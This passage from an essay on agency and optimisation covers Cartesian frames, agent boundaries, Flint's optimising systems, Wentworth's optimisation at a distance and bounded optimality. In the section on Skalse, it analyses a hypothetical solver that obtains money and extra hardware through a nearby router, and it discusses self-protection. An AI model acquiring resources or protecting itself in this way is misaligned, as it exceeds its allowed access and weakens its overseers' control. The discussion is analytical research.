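- a function that gives a world in W for each pair of an agent option and an environment option

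When there are few options, the frame is a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns, and the resulting worlds as cells. The table of levers above is a frame for the belt robot, and swapping its rows and columns gives a frame for the gate robot. In mathematical form, the missing-options objection is that both frames contain the same four worlds, so a utility function over those worlds is the same for both and does not determine which robot's options are the rows.

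The same method can move the boundary within a single robot. Suppose a robot can work fast or slowly, and its battery controller can supply full power or save power. The floor may be dry or wet. In this frame the controller is part of the agent, and each cell gives the number of boxes shelved:

| Agent's option | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, full power | 10 | 6 |
| Fast, saving power | 2 | 1 |
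| Slow, full power | 5 | 5 |
| Slow, saving power | 4 | 4 |

The agent should work fast on full power, which is best on either floor. Now move the controller into the environment:

| Agent's option | Full power, dry | Full power, wet | Saving power, dry | Saving power, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Slow | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

All eight worlds are still there with the same numbers of boxes, but working fast is no longer best in every column. The agent could previously guarantee 6 boxes. Now it can guarantee only 4, by working slowly. If the controller supplies full power 40 per cent of the time and each floor is equally likely, working fast gives 4.1 boxes on average and working slowly gives 4.4, so the agent should work slowly. (The probabilities are an addition to the theory, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave without a measure of how likely the columns are.)

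They call this move externalising and its reverse internalising. Externalising is like moving from a whole team's point of view to that of one member, for whom the other members' choices are part of the situation. They distinguish it from committing, in which an agent gives up some of its options and the environment stays the same. If the robot promised never to work fast, it would lose the top row of the last table, and four of the eight worlds would become impossible. Externalising the controller leaves all eight possible but gives the agent less control over which one occurs.

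The theory also treats two frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns. If somebody disconnected the belt lever, pulling it and leaving it alone would give identical rows, so the robot would in effect have one option. Two actions count as separate options only if they can lead to different worlds. If the worlds describe only the boxes, the movement of the robot's arm doesn't count as a difference.

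Cartesian frames can describe exactly what changes when the line between agent and environment moves, but they do not determine where it should go. The theory assumes that the agent can freely choose among the options in A, an ability Emmy lacks, so it does not solve the five-and-ten problem.

### A boundary we choose

One response is that nothing in the world settles where to draw the line between agent and environment. Abel and colleagues defend this view for agency as a whole, arguing that every condition for being an agent, including the boundary, depends on a prior choice by the observer. For instance, whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which causes we include. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we could describe falling as the wall's action, but it seems better to trace the fall to the ball and its operator.

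Which goal a system has also depends on the observer's choice. A broken thermostat that always sends a setting of 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. A rock fits the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that gives every outcome 0. An observer therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations, to decide which of these goals are meaningful. Whether a system adapts also depends on the definition chosen. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs counts as adapting if a change of output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

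An idea credited to the researcher John Wentworth makes the choice look even more arbitrary. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature within a range by switching a heater on and off, but the room's temperature also switches the thermostat on and off. We can therefore describe either one as optimising the other.

This symmetry holds only if optimising is a pattern of behaviour. If it means storing a model of the world and searching for actions that serve a goal, neither the thermostat nor the room optimises. A robot that plans its route does, but the shelves around it do not, so swapping the descriptions of robot and shelves would leave out the robot's planning.

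According to Jiang, moving the boundary doesn't change a fixed policy's average total reward from a given starting situation, but it can change which policy is best and how much reward that policy earns. In the battery example, a robot that always works fast shelves 4.1 boxes on average whether or not the agent includes the controller. But the best achievable average is 8 boxes if the agent includes the controller, and 4.4 if it doesn't.

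Jiang's extreme case is a game simulated on a computer, where the boundary lies beyond the random-number generator. If the generator's state counts as part of the situation the agent faces, nothing in the game is random. The optimal agent for this boundary knows the result of every dice roll in advance, so it is little use as a standard for a player who sees only the screen.

An expert who sees more than the learner may also be useless as a teacher. In one example, a game ends in a win with probability p, which earlier moves can raise from 0.5 up to 1. Jiang changes the last step so that the game ends in one of two hidden states, each with its own winning button. A learner who cannot tell the states apart still wins with probability p by pressing the likelier button. An expert who sees the hidden state always presses the right button, so the expert has no reason to raise p and may play the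 earlier moves in any way. A learner who copies the expert therefore doesn't learn which earlier moves raise p.

These cases are also the best argument against treating the boundary as purely a matter of choice. Suppose an engineer describes the battery controller as part of the robot, but no wire connects the robot's planner to the controller. The planner chooses "fast, full power" and predicts 8 boxes. The controller still saves power 60 per cent of the time, so the robot shelves 4.1, fewer than if it had worked slowly. The engineer was free to draw the boundary there, but the plan is worse because the boundary doesn't match what the planner can affect. Many boundaries may be reasonable for a given system, but not all are equally good for planning.

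Frame-dependence gives little support to the utility-only view. If we must choose a boundary before we can ask whether something is an agent, a theory of agents needs a boundary. And if an agent's goals depend on the observer's choices as much as its boundary does, we have no reason to keep the utility function and discard the boundary.

### A boundary in nature

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, holds that the boundaries of living systems are real features of the world. His examples include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border. His definition builds on the statistical concept of a Markov blanket. A set of variables is a Markov blanket for a system if, once we know their values, the inside and the outside give no further information about each other. For example, if everything a cell's surroundings do to its interior passes through the membrane, someone who knows the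 full state of the membrane learns nothing more about the interior by studying the surroundings.

Critch also divides the boundary into a passive part, which carries influence inwards, and an active part, which carries influence outwards. He calls the protected interior the viscera. The separation only has to be approximate, but the boundary and the viscera must together carry out a decision-making process that maintains this arrangement. In the warehouse robot, the computer would be the viscera, the camera cable a passive part of the boundary and the motor cable an active part. The casing would keep most other influences out.

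The definition usually fits the robot well, but it fits badly when a box falls on the robot, because the box affects the computer through the casing and not the camera cable. If we required perfect separation, the robot would have no boundary, since a heavy enough box can always get through the casing. If we allow approximate separation, someone has to decide how much leakage is acceptable, and different answers can pick out different systems.

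A more serious problem is that many things have boundaries of this kind. Cells are enclosed in organs, organs in people, and people in countries. Each may be physically separate, but that doesn't settle whose options to put in the rows of the table. Critch's definition has to settle this through its requirement of a decision-making process, but an account of decision-making is what we were looking for. The two robots that run the same program also have separate casings and cables, yet it is still an open question whether they make one decision or two.

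### A boundary found by experiment

A third approach is to interfere with a system and see what changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

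Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.3. The experimenter then moves the cheese, so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The mouse starts going left. It also changes direction if the experimenter alters the ice so that it usually slides the wrong way. Its choice of direction is therefore a decision.

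The experimenter can find the mouse's goal by disconnecting parts of the system. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, yet the mouse still responds when the experimenter moves the cheese, so getting the cheese is the goal. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies every decision and goal under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes.

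A thermostat is not an agent under this test, because it would keep switching on its heater in cold rooms even if somebody had turned the heater into a cooler. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Similarly, the training of a reinforcement-learning program usually counts as an agent, but the finished policy usually does not if it no longer learns. A battery controller that always saves power below 20 per cent charge would also fail the test, which is a reason to treat it as part of the robot's environment.

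The number of agents the algorithm finds also depends on the model's level of detail. Some reinforcement-learning programs contain an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward for each one. The actor's goal is to pick the actions with the highest predicted reward, and the critic's is to make its predictions match the actual rewards. When the model includes all these variables, the algorithm finds two agents. In a coarser model that leaves out the critic, it finds only one, whose goal is the reward itself. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate.

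This dependence on the choice of variables is the main weakness of the experimental approach. If the experimenter leaves a goal out of the model, the algorithm labels that goal's immediate causes as goals, and it likewise labels the immediate effects of an omitted decision as decisions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on the frame, and Abel and colleagues cite this to support their own view. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the algorithm can find an agent in one model but not in another that is essentially the same, because only one includes separate variables for the rules that govern the other variables. The paper proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness in place of a yes-or-no test. Even so, the experimenter chooses only the variables, and the mouse still determines whether it turns left when the cheese moves.

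One of the algorithm's failures bears directly on the utility-only view. A person and a robot work towards the same goal, which the person knows and the robot has to infer from what the person does. Each makes two decisions. The algorithm correctly maps how these decisions depend on one another, but it assigns all four to a single agent because it groups decisions by the goals they serve. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a mistake and hope to correct it, perhaps by considering what each party knows when it decides.

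The algorithm would group the two lever robots in the same way. Someone who believes a utility function is the whole agent could accept this and say there is one agent with two arms, and its best act is to pull both levers and shelve 100 boxes. But if the robots run different programs and cannot signal to each other, nothing in the warehouse can choose for both levers. The robot at the gate controls only one lever, and it should leave the gate shut if it expects the belt to stay off.

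## Describing optimisation without naming an optimiser

Suppose somebody scatters the boxes from a warehouse shelf across the floor one night, and robots have them back on the shelf by the next evening. An observer can check that the boxes return to the shelf from almost any starting arrangement, without deciding which robot made which choice or where each robot ends and the floor begins. The best case for doing without the agent-environment distinction starts from facts like this. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) describes optimisation as something a whole physical system does, without singling out any part as the optimiser.

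### Basins and targets

Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of configurations into a small set, even when something disturbs it along the way. A configuration is a complete arrangement of everything in the system. The large set is the basin of attraction, and the small one is the target set, which mathematicians who study changing systems call an attractor.

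One of Flint's examples is a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. If an intruder knocks down a wall at night, the crew rebuilds it the next day. The basin contains every arrangement with living builders and usable materials, and the target set contains the arrangements in which those materials form the house in the blueprint. A disturbance that kills the crew pushes the system out of its basin, and he then says the system has died.

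Many physical systems fail the definition. If someone moves one billiard ball while the others are still rolling, they all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite nudged into a new orbit has no tendency to return to the old one.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier defined optimisation in terms of an agent's preferences, as putting part of the world into a state that the agent ranks highly and that would rarely arise by chance. Flint starts from how a system responds to disturbance, so he doesn't need to identify an agent before asking whether optimisation is happening.

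He compares optimising systems on three scales. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A self-driving car may still reach its destination if a crane sets it down on a different street, but not if someone alters critical code in its memory. Duality is how far we can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it works on. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target without making it any worse at reaching it. A robot that moves a vase is highly retargetable, because changing a few memory cells would make it take the vase to another table.

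### A ball, a robot and a tree

A ball in a valley is one of the simplest optimising systems. The basin is every position on the slopes, and the target is the bottom. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The basin and target stay the same, but the system responds differently to disturbances.

| Disturbance | Ball alone | Ball with robot |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pushes the ball back up the slope | It rolls down again | It rolls down again |
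| Someone builds a barrier across the slope | It stops at the barrier | The robot lifts it over |
| Someone flips a critical bit in the robot's memory | Does not apply | The robot may stop working |
| Someone reverses a sign in the robot's goal | Does not apply | The robot carries the ball to the top |

The robot makes the system robust to obstacles but fragile to damage in the robot's code. Few microscopic changes would stop a ball from rolling downhill, but many would stop a computer from working.

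The utility-only view has trouble distinguishing these two systems, because a utility function that gives higher numbers to lower resting places fits the ball alone and the ball with the robot equally well. The systems differ in the disturbances they can withstand, and describing that requires knowing how they behave as well as which states they tend towards. Flint's account therefore offers a way to drop the agent-environment distinction without treating the utility function as a complete description.

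Flint's account gives more support to the claim that self-protection needs no separate goal. Suppose the robot in the valley steps aside when a rock comes loose above it. The system has become robust to a disturbance that would otherwise have disabled the robot, and the target is still only to have the ball at the bottom. The parcel depot gets the same robustness by replacing wrecked robots.

A tree has much lower duality than the robot and the ball. Flint imagines a sealed region 100 metres on each side, containing fertile soil, air and one tree. From any configuration with a viable tree or seed, the region moves towards one of many configurations with a full-grown tree. The tree will grow again even if someone shifts the soil, strips off leaves or cuts the trunk at its base.

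Flint concludes that the tree doesn't divide into an engine and an object of optimisation. Its DNA might seem to be the engine, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life and guides its growth, but a strand of DNA does nothing without the cell around it and the tree's supply of energy and water. Every cell also carries a copy, so damage to a few copies makes little difference. To give the tree a new target, such as leaves of another shape, someone would have to change the genes in all its cells at once.

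One of Daniel Filan's two test cases is a bottle cap. The cap keeps the water in a tiny share of the places it could otherwise reach, so some definitions would count the cap as an optimiser. Flint says the capped bottle isn't an optimising system, because the water starts in the target set and just stays there. If someone puts one water molecule outside the bottle, nothing brings it back.

The other case is a person working to make money, who would soon stop without a liver. Flint thinks there is no answer to whether the liver is optimising the person's income, just as we can't say whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The person and the surrounding economy form an optimising system, and the liver is one of many parts it needs. Filan disagrees and regards a liver as an optimiser of its own tasks, such as keeping the body's chemistry stable, but not of its owner's income.

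*The ground of optimization* may dismiss the question too early. *Optimizer*, a short research page on when an optimising system contains an optimiser, proposes comparing two states of a system that differ only in one region. If only one state leads to optimisation, that is good evidence that the region is responsible. The robot passes this test when the valley has a barrier across it, since replacing the robot with scrap metal leaves the ball stuck. A tree also passes if we compare it with a stone in the same soil. So even if nothing inside the tree drives the optimisation, we can reasonably separate the tree from the ground it grows in.

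The liver also passes this test, because replacing it with something inert stops the person's bank balance from rising. *Optimizer* acknowledges that the test may be insufficient for another reason: in some systems one could construct, changing any one part produces optimisation but changing several together does not. The test finds parts that matter, but it doesn't distinguish a part that steers from a part that the steering depends on.

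### Target sets or utility functions

AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah responded to the essay by suggesting that a utility function should replace the target set, because it can rank all configurations rather than only divide them into those inside the set and those outside it. An optimising system would then be one that robustly tends to increase the function's value. Ngo gave the example of somebody who wants to travel as fast as possible. They have no target speed, because they would always prefer to go a little faster.

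Flint agreed that target sets handle such cases badly, but he saw a problem with using a preference ordering instead. If we may choose the ordering after seeing a system's behaviour, we can always invent one that the system climbs, so every system is an optimising system. He thought it might work to require that the ordering have a compact description, or a more compact one than rival explanations, but he called this "quite dicey". He wanted to keep the idea that a system gets back on track when pushed off course.

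Ngo responded with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. Someone takes the rock out, and nothing further happens. It is hard to see what utility function would describe the rock's behaviour, other than one that gives every configuration the same value. Flint accepted this, and noted that the constant function corresponds to a target set as large as the whole basin. Such a system has a degree of optimisation of zero, so a utility-based definition lacks a measure of how tightly the function constrains the system.

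Bits are a simple measure of optimisation towards a target set. A marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. After someone tips and shakes the box, the marble is equally likely to be in any of the 4 slots on the lower side. The possibilities have halved twice, which is 2 bits of optimisation. For a ranking, we could use the share of all configurations that score at least as well as the one the system reaches. With a constant function, that share is always 1, which gives 0 bits.

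The same measure assigns little optimisation to systems that maximise entropy, another function that fits nearly everything. Closed physical systems tend towards higher entropy, which roughly means towards states that their parts can make up in more ways, so we could call every closed system an entropy maximiser. If 100 coins are shaken in a tray, they will probably show between 40 and 60 heads. But about 96 per cent of all possible arrangements do, so reaching that range takes only 0.05 bits of optimisation. Reaching 100 heads would take 100 bits. Flint similarly argues that the universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimising system, because almost all of its possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy.

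### What makes a target small

These measurements depend on how we count configurations. Suppose a program sets one variable to zero at every step. If the variable has 64 bits, the program reduces 2^64 possible values to one, which is 64 bits of optimisation. With a 128-bit variable it does twice as much optimisation, although the task is no harder. We could make any system look as powerful as we liked by adding such a variable to its description. Choosing the simplest adequate description would rule out the worst cases, but two careful observers could still disagree about which description is simplest.

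Entropy causes a deeper problem. If we count every atom, a closed system's target is never smaller than its basin, so no closed system optimises. When the ball settles at the bottom of the valley, the energy of its motion becomes heat in the ground, and there are at least as many microscopic arrangements of ball and ground as before. A mushroom that grows from spores in a sealed jar of soil also raises the entropy of the jar. The ball's target is small only because we count positions of the ball and ignore the motion of atoms in the ground.

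The choice of what to count is reasonable, but somebody has to make it. Flint addresses a related worry, that any sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays. He suggests either assuming an outside source of power or asking only whether the system moves towards its target up to some time T. According to *Defining optimization*, a research page that collects hard cases, optimisation may be a temporary property of a system's path. The path of an ergodic system eventually spreads over the whole range of possible states, so a shelf that fills up in such a system will eventually empty again.

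It also matters what we count as part of the system and what we count as a disturbance. Without thrusters, the satellite does not tend to return to its orbit after a nudge. But in a low orbit, drag from the thin air slows it down, so it tends towards another target, wreckage on the ground. If it has thrusters that correct its course, it also tends to stay in its assigned orbit. The physics is the same whichever target we consider. For the wreckage target, drag is part of the optimising system and the thrusters are a disturbance, and these roles are reversed for the orbit target.

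Flint therefore doesn't need to decide where the agent ends, but he still needs to decide where the system ends, which of its features count, and which events are disturbances. Most people would make these choices the same way for the building crew and the tree. That agreement is useful, but it comes from the observers' interests as well as from the system.

Ngo pressed this point about disturbances with the example of turning off a powerful AI. This may take only the flick of a switch, a tiny physical movement, yet it ends the optimisation completely. To explain why this is a large disturbance, we seem to need to know already which part of the system does the optimising. Ngo would prefer to define optimisation by the computation a system performs, for instance by whether it plans towards a goal using abstractions. That would exclude the ball, but he accepted that it would also exclude evolution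 and might need broadening.

### A utility function for any behaviour

The worry that every system maximises some utility function applies to agents as much as to optimising systems. For example, 100 lamps in a row might light up or stay dark one after another, in a fixed and patternless order. If a utility function gives 1 to the sequence that actually occurs and 0 to all the rest, the lamps achieve the highest possible utility. A function defined this way would give the same result for any sequence.

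Writing this function down takes about 100 bits, because it has to include the whole sequence. Listing the behaviour takes about as many, and the list doesn't need the additional statement that the lamps maximise something. The utility function therefore explains nothing, and it doesn't predict what a 101st lamp would do. *Defining optimization* doesn't regard trivial targets as a serious threat to a definition of optimisation, but says that a good definition has to clear up the matter.

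Flint's requirement that the system recover from disturbance is one way to do so. If somebody switches the 50th lamp the wrong way, the other lamps carry on as before, nobody corrects the 50th, and the whole sequence scores 0. The building crew, by contrast, would have rebuilt the wall if it had been damaged.

Simplicity offers another way. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 100 trips to the shelf. On each trip one of two aisles is blocked, at random, and the robot takes the other. A list of which aisle was blocked and which one the robot took on every trip needs 200 bits. Now suppose it takes 30 bits to state that the robot acts to get boxes to the shelf, including enough about planning to work out what follows. The blocked aisles still take 100 bits, but the robot's choices follow from them and the goal, so the total is 130. If each bit saved doubles the weight we give to an explanation,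 the goal is favoured by a factor of 2 to the power 70, or about 10 to the power 21. It also predicts the next trip. (The figure of 30 bits is invented, and in practice depends on the language in which we write the description.)

This comparison shows that the goal gives a shorter description than a list, but a simple rule might be shorter still. "The robot takes whichever aisle is open" might need only 10 bits, which would bring the total down to 110, below the total for the goal. To tell whether the goal or the rule is right, an observer would have to change the situation, say by moving the shelf so that the open aisle leads away from it. A robot that acts to fill the shelf would then look for another way round, while a robot that follows the rule would still take the open aisle.

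Inferring a utility function from physical behaviour without first marking out an agent raises a further difficulty. The 30-bit description is about the robot. Suppose we leave the robot out and say only that the warehouse follows the world history with the most boxes on the shelf. This predicts that both aisles will always be clear and that boxes will slide onto the shelf by themselves, which is wrong on the first trip. To be accurate, the description must specify that the goal explains the robot's movements but not the blockages.

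If the laws of physics are deterministic, they allow exactly one history from the warehouse's starting state. A defender of the utility-only view who restricted the comparison to physically possible histories would then leave the utility function with no alternatives to rank. Letting the robot's movements vary would make the function informative again, but that requires an option set, as with the two levers.

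### The same agent in different worlds

Duality was meant to measure how far a system divides into engine and object, and Flint expected dualistic systems to tolerate disturbances to the object better than disturbances to the engine. A well-built AI would break this pattern because it could keep working after losing a server or having a hard drive corrupted, and ideally it would survive small bugs in its own code. The more such damage it tolerated, the less it would look like a separate engine by this measure, even though it would still be what changes the rest of the world. Flint agreed that duality is a poor way to detect whether a system contains something like an AI. He thought present systems are dualistic largely because they rely on hardware that the world around them rarely disturbs, and he hoped for designs that recover from damage to their own machinery.

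Shah used Flint's definition to redefine some familiar ideas about AI. In his version, an object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment turns the whole into an optimising system for the target. The more numerous and varied the tasks an object can solve this way, the more generally intelligent it is. Shah noted that this is too broad. An accounting program solves the task of producing correct accounts when its environment includes an accountant. Requiring the system to withstand disturbances to the accountant's behaviour might exclude the program.

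This is a natural use of the theory, and it reintroduces the distinction between agent and environment. To add an object to an environment, we must be able to say what the object is and what the environment was like without it. Comparing its performance across tasks also requires us to recognise it as the same object each time.

Kosoy argues in a review of *The ground of optimization* that Flint's definition misses an essential property of agents. An agent can steer an entire class of possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, so agency is optimisation plus learning. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley without learning anything about valleys. In the warehouse, a robot with a fixed route to one shelf may be part of a robust optimising system as long as the shelf stays put, but in an unfamiliar building it would need to learn where things are.

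She thinks the omission matters for anyone studying the dangers of AI. If optimisation alone were the danger, the subject would have to include pandemics, since bacteria optimise for infection, and runaway global warming, which call for very different remedies. She also asks for an example of an AI that is an optimising system but not an agent, because Flint's example of a non-agent is a tree. Flint had already made a similar concession, that a galaxy with a black hole in the middle satisfies his definition because it will tend towards having a bigger one, though this has little to do with agency.

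Flint hoped that starting from optimising systems would avoid the problems described in *Embedded Agency*, such as an agent reasoning about actions it will not take. Kosoy replies that nearly the whole problem is how to define learning without bringing in an unphysical dualism, so a theory that leaves out learning can't solve it. Flint's theory avoids the five-and-ten problem, for example, only because nothing in it has to choose between five and ten dollars.

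Her own criterion also depends on some separation between agent and environment. To say that a robot would succeed in many different warehouses, we have to hold something about the robot fixed while we vary the warehouse. Infra-Bayesian physicalism holds the agent's program fixed, and a utility function alone does not provide that program.

### Optimisation at a distance

In *Optimization at a Distance*, John Wentworth (2022) distinguishes the optimiser from what it optimises but tries to avoid drawing an exact line between them. He starts from a network of cause and effect that contains both the agent and its environment. The conventional boundary cuts this network in two.

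Wentworth sees three problems with this picture. First, many tiny interactions cross any physical surface, such as air molecules bumping into a person's hair, and few of them look like actions. Second, people move the boundary. A driver may identify with the car, and someone who loses a limb stops counting it as part of themselves. Third, we could draw a boundary around a rock and say that it wants to do exactly what it does.

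Wentworth's solution is to require an agent to optimise something far away, meaning that many layers of cause and effect lie in between. For a person planning a party next month, each layer could be the state of the world at some moment before the party. Most details of what the person does now will be lost along the way. Things this far apart interact only through the information that survives all the layers, which is usually a fairly small summary. Wentworth calls this result the Telephone Theorem. He redefines actions as the part of the summary that flows out from the agent, and observations as the part that flows in.

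Random collisions between hair and air molecules mostly don't matter, because they affect the party only through general quantities like temperature. The boundary can also move without changing much, since the same invitations arrive whether we draw it at the planner's skin or at the edge of their desk. This would explain why it often makes no difference whether we count a gripper as part of the robot. Moving the boundary to a completely different part of the world could still change which agent we are talking about.

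The marble shows how influence fades. After someone has tipped the box, the marble is in one of 4 slots out of 16. Now suppose that, with probability 0.5, a passer-by knocks the box and scatters the marble over all 16 at random. Each of the 4 slots then has a probability of about 0.156, and each of the other 12 about 0.031. A standard measure of how far this differs from pure chance is

Σ p × log₂(p/q), summed over all slots,

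where p is the slot's probability now and q is the 1/16 it would have had if nobody had tipped the box. The result falls from 2 bits to 0.45. In general, further steps that treat the marble the same way whether or not anyone tipped the box can reduce this number but never increase it. An agent that still has a large effect many layers away must have arranged its actions so that their effects add up. Wentworth compares this to a phased array, in which many small antennas send out waves timed to combine into one strong beam.

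There is an obvious objection. Any goal that concerns distant events can be turned into a goal about present actions:

u′(A) = E[u(X) given do(A)]

X is the distant outcome, and "do(A)" means we set the action to A and let everything else follow. For the warehouse robot choosing between its usual route and the shortcut, u′ gives 100 to the usual route and 94.5 to the shortcut. An observer could therefore say that the robot optimises only its own choice of route. Wentworth replies that the conversion doesn't generally work in the other direction. A rock can count as optimising its own movements, but those movements need not serve any distant outcome. Nearly every system optimises nearby things, and requiring distance is meant to exclude these trivial cases.

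Wentworth did not prove in the essay that requiring effects at a distance rules out trivial cases such as a rock. A person could watch a rock and press buttons according to its condition, which would give the rock distant effects. Asked whether the optimiser would then be the rock, the person or both, Wentworth said that the essay was not meant to settle this. Distance is one necessary condition. Another is that the optimisation should survive changes in the environment, which is much the same as Flint's robustness. Wentworth's account covers the agent's influence on its environment and leaves for later the case in which the two keep responding to each other.

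The account allows an agent's body to be part of the optimiser at one time and part of what is optimised at a later time. One reader pointed to bacteria, which follow chemicals right next to them. Wentworth answered that most things like bacteria and people are optimising their own future state, and that this state is far from the present decision. When the warehouse robot steers around a leaning stack, the computer that makes the decision is part of the optimiser, and the same computer a minute later is among the things being optimised.

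## What physical embodiment adds to optimisation

On the utility-only view, the warehouse robot's computer is worth keeping only because it will help to shelve boxes. Work on computation, robotics and biology suggests that a body matters in other ways too. A further difficulty is that some systems have a goal and a body but no reason to protect the body.

### Running on a body without protecting it

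The AI researcher Joar Skalse separates two meanings of "optimiser" that writers on AI safety often confuse. The first is something that solves a formal problem. A SAT solver, for example, takes a list of logical conditions and searches for a way to make each variable true or false so that all the conditions hold. The second is something that pushes its surroundings in a particular direction, as a person does.

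A system can run an optimisation algorithm without steering its surroundings, or the reverse. If someone wired a program that solves equations to a robot's motors, its answers would be unlikely to move boxes towards a shelf. A simple reinforcement-learning program may only keep a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. With enough practice it steers its surroundings reliably, although Skalse would say that it runs no optimisation algorithm.

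Suppose the warehouse uses a SAT solver to work out how the night's boxes can fit on the shelf, and the solver's computer stands under a leaning stack. A collapse would end the search, but the solver has no reason to prevent it. The solver scores each assignment of true or false to its variables by how many conditions it satisfies, and that score does not depend on whether the computer survives.

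One objection is that only physical computers run, never abstract algorithms. We match a computer's physical states to the algorithm's variables and steps, but the computer is rearranging the matter it is made of. On this argument, every solver already optimises its surroundings. We overlook this because engineers have confined the effects to a small region of memory, and that confinement might fail.

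Skalse replies by comparing a program that solves equations with one that tries to put its own computer into a certain state. Both run on physical machines but do different things, and the equation solver may well be better at equations. Any running computer also warms the room, but it has no target temperature, since it does nothing to restore the warmth if somebody opens a window.

The objection is stronger when the solver searches for faster ways to do its own work. One candidate program might make the circuits emit radio waves, reach a nearby router, obtain money and order extra hardware, then finish the calculation sooner than any ordinary program could. If the solver scores candidates by the actual time they take, and can predict all this, it will choose that program. If it scores them by a fixed formula for the number of steps, the extra hardware doesn't improve the program's score.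 Training can also turn a solver into a system that steers its surroundings, because a process that keeps adjusting a program from outside may favour strategies that work through those surroundings.

People who discuss Skalse's distinction also disagree about whether a capable system would know by default that it has a body. Those who expect it to know argue that a system able to find patterns can find them in its own thinking, for example by noticing that it has just pictured a tree. If it can examine its own reasoning, it may find that it has an associative memory and tends to build models in layers, recognise both features from articles about AI, and conclude that it is a program on a computer. To prevent this, designers would have to keep everything the system learns about itself out of its world model, and nobody in the discussion knew how to do that.

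Skalse is unsure whether an AI would model itself as part of its environment, and suspects that a dualistic AI, which does not, may be easier to build. A powerful search algorithm inside a system also need not have access to the system's world model. AIXI is some evidence for Skalse's view, since its hypotheses leave out its own computer. But AIXI is an idealisation, and a practical system trained on text about computers would have much more evidence about what it is.

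A solver that scored only truth values would have no reason to protect its computer, even if it knew the computer existed. A defender of the utility-only view can accept all of this, because the view's claim about self-protection concerns utility functions over world histories, and the solver doesn't have one. Behaviour may not reveal which kind of utility function a machine has, since ranking programs by the formula and ranking them by clock time can give the same result until one of the programs can order hardware.

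### The best program depends on the machine

The argument for self-protection treats the body as either working or broken. A working body can also be fast or slow, and this affects what the agent should do. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) proposes a standard of rationality that takes the machine into account.

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Calculating expected utility takes time, so no real machine behaves like this in a complicated environment. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock. Letting the agent choose what to calculate doesn't remove the problem, because making that choice takes time as well.

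Russell and Subramanian therefore compare whole programs instead of single actions. They describe a physical agent as a program l running on a machine M, and give the pair a value in an environment E:

V(l, M, E) = U(the history that results when l runs on M in E)

A program is bounded-optimal for a machine M if no other program that M can run has a higher value. When the environment is uncertain, a program's value is its average over the possible environments. A bounded-optimal program always exists. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power 67 million programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results at tournament chess, though nobody knows which.

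The box-shelving robot shows how the best choice of route can depend on the robot's computer. The usual route is worth 100 boxes. The shortcut is worth 94.5 if the risk of collapse is 10 per cent, and 103.95 if it is 1 per cent. Suppose the two risks are equally common, and the robot has two seconds to choose a route after it sees the stack. A fast computer can assess the stack in one second, but a slow one needs three.

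| Program | Fast computer | Slow computer |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the usual route | 100 | 100 |
| Always take the shortcut | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Assess the stack, then choose | 102.0 | Too late to choose |

The two robots have the same utility function and surroundings, but the slow robot's best program is more cautious. The fast robot should assess each stack, whereas the slow one can't do so quickly enough and should always keep away.

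Russell and Subramanian work out the best programs for a machine that sorts letters by postcode. If the next letter comes at a known time, the machine should run the most accurate reading method that will finish before then. If the time is unpredictable, it can be better to run a quick method first and slower ones afterwards, so that the machine has some answer ready whenever it is interrupted. In simulations with about six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, with no additional computing power.

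The defender replies that a computer's speed is one more fact about the world, which an accurate model would include, and that the same function U scores both robots' histories. That is correct, and it means that what the agent wants can be described without mentioning the machine. Russell and Subramanian place even deadlines mainly in the utility function. A clock striking noon can mark a deadline or a start time, depending on whether the utility function counts only the actions before noon or only those after it.

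Speed cannot move into the utility function in this way. Searching for the best program means varying the program l while holding the machine M and the environment E fixed, and M determines which programs are available. The available programs are again an option set, and the machine and its surroundings are both outside what is being chosen. Russell and Subramanian also write that the utility function is external to the agent and defines the designer's problem, and that the program need not represent it anywhere. An always-cautious robot could be bounded-optimal for shelving boxes without representing the number of boxes.

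The theory's machine is a fixed interpreter that nothing in the environment can alter. So the theory handles a slow computer well, but not a computer that slows down because a box falls on it.

### Work done by the body

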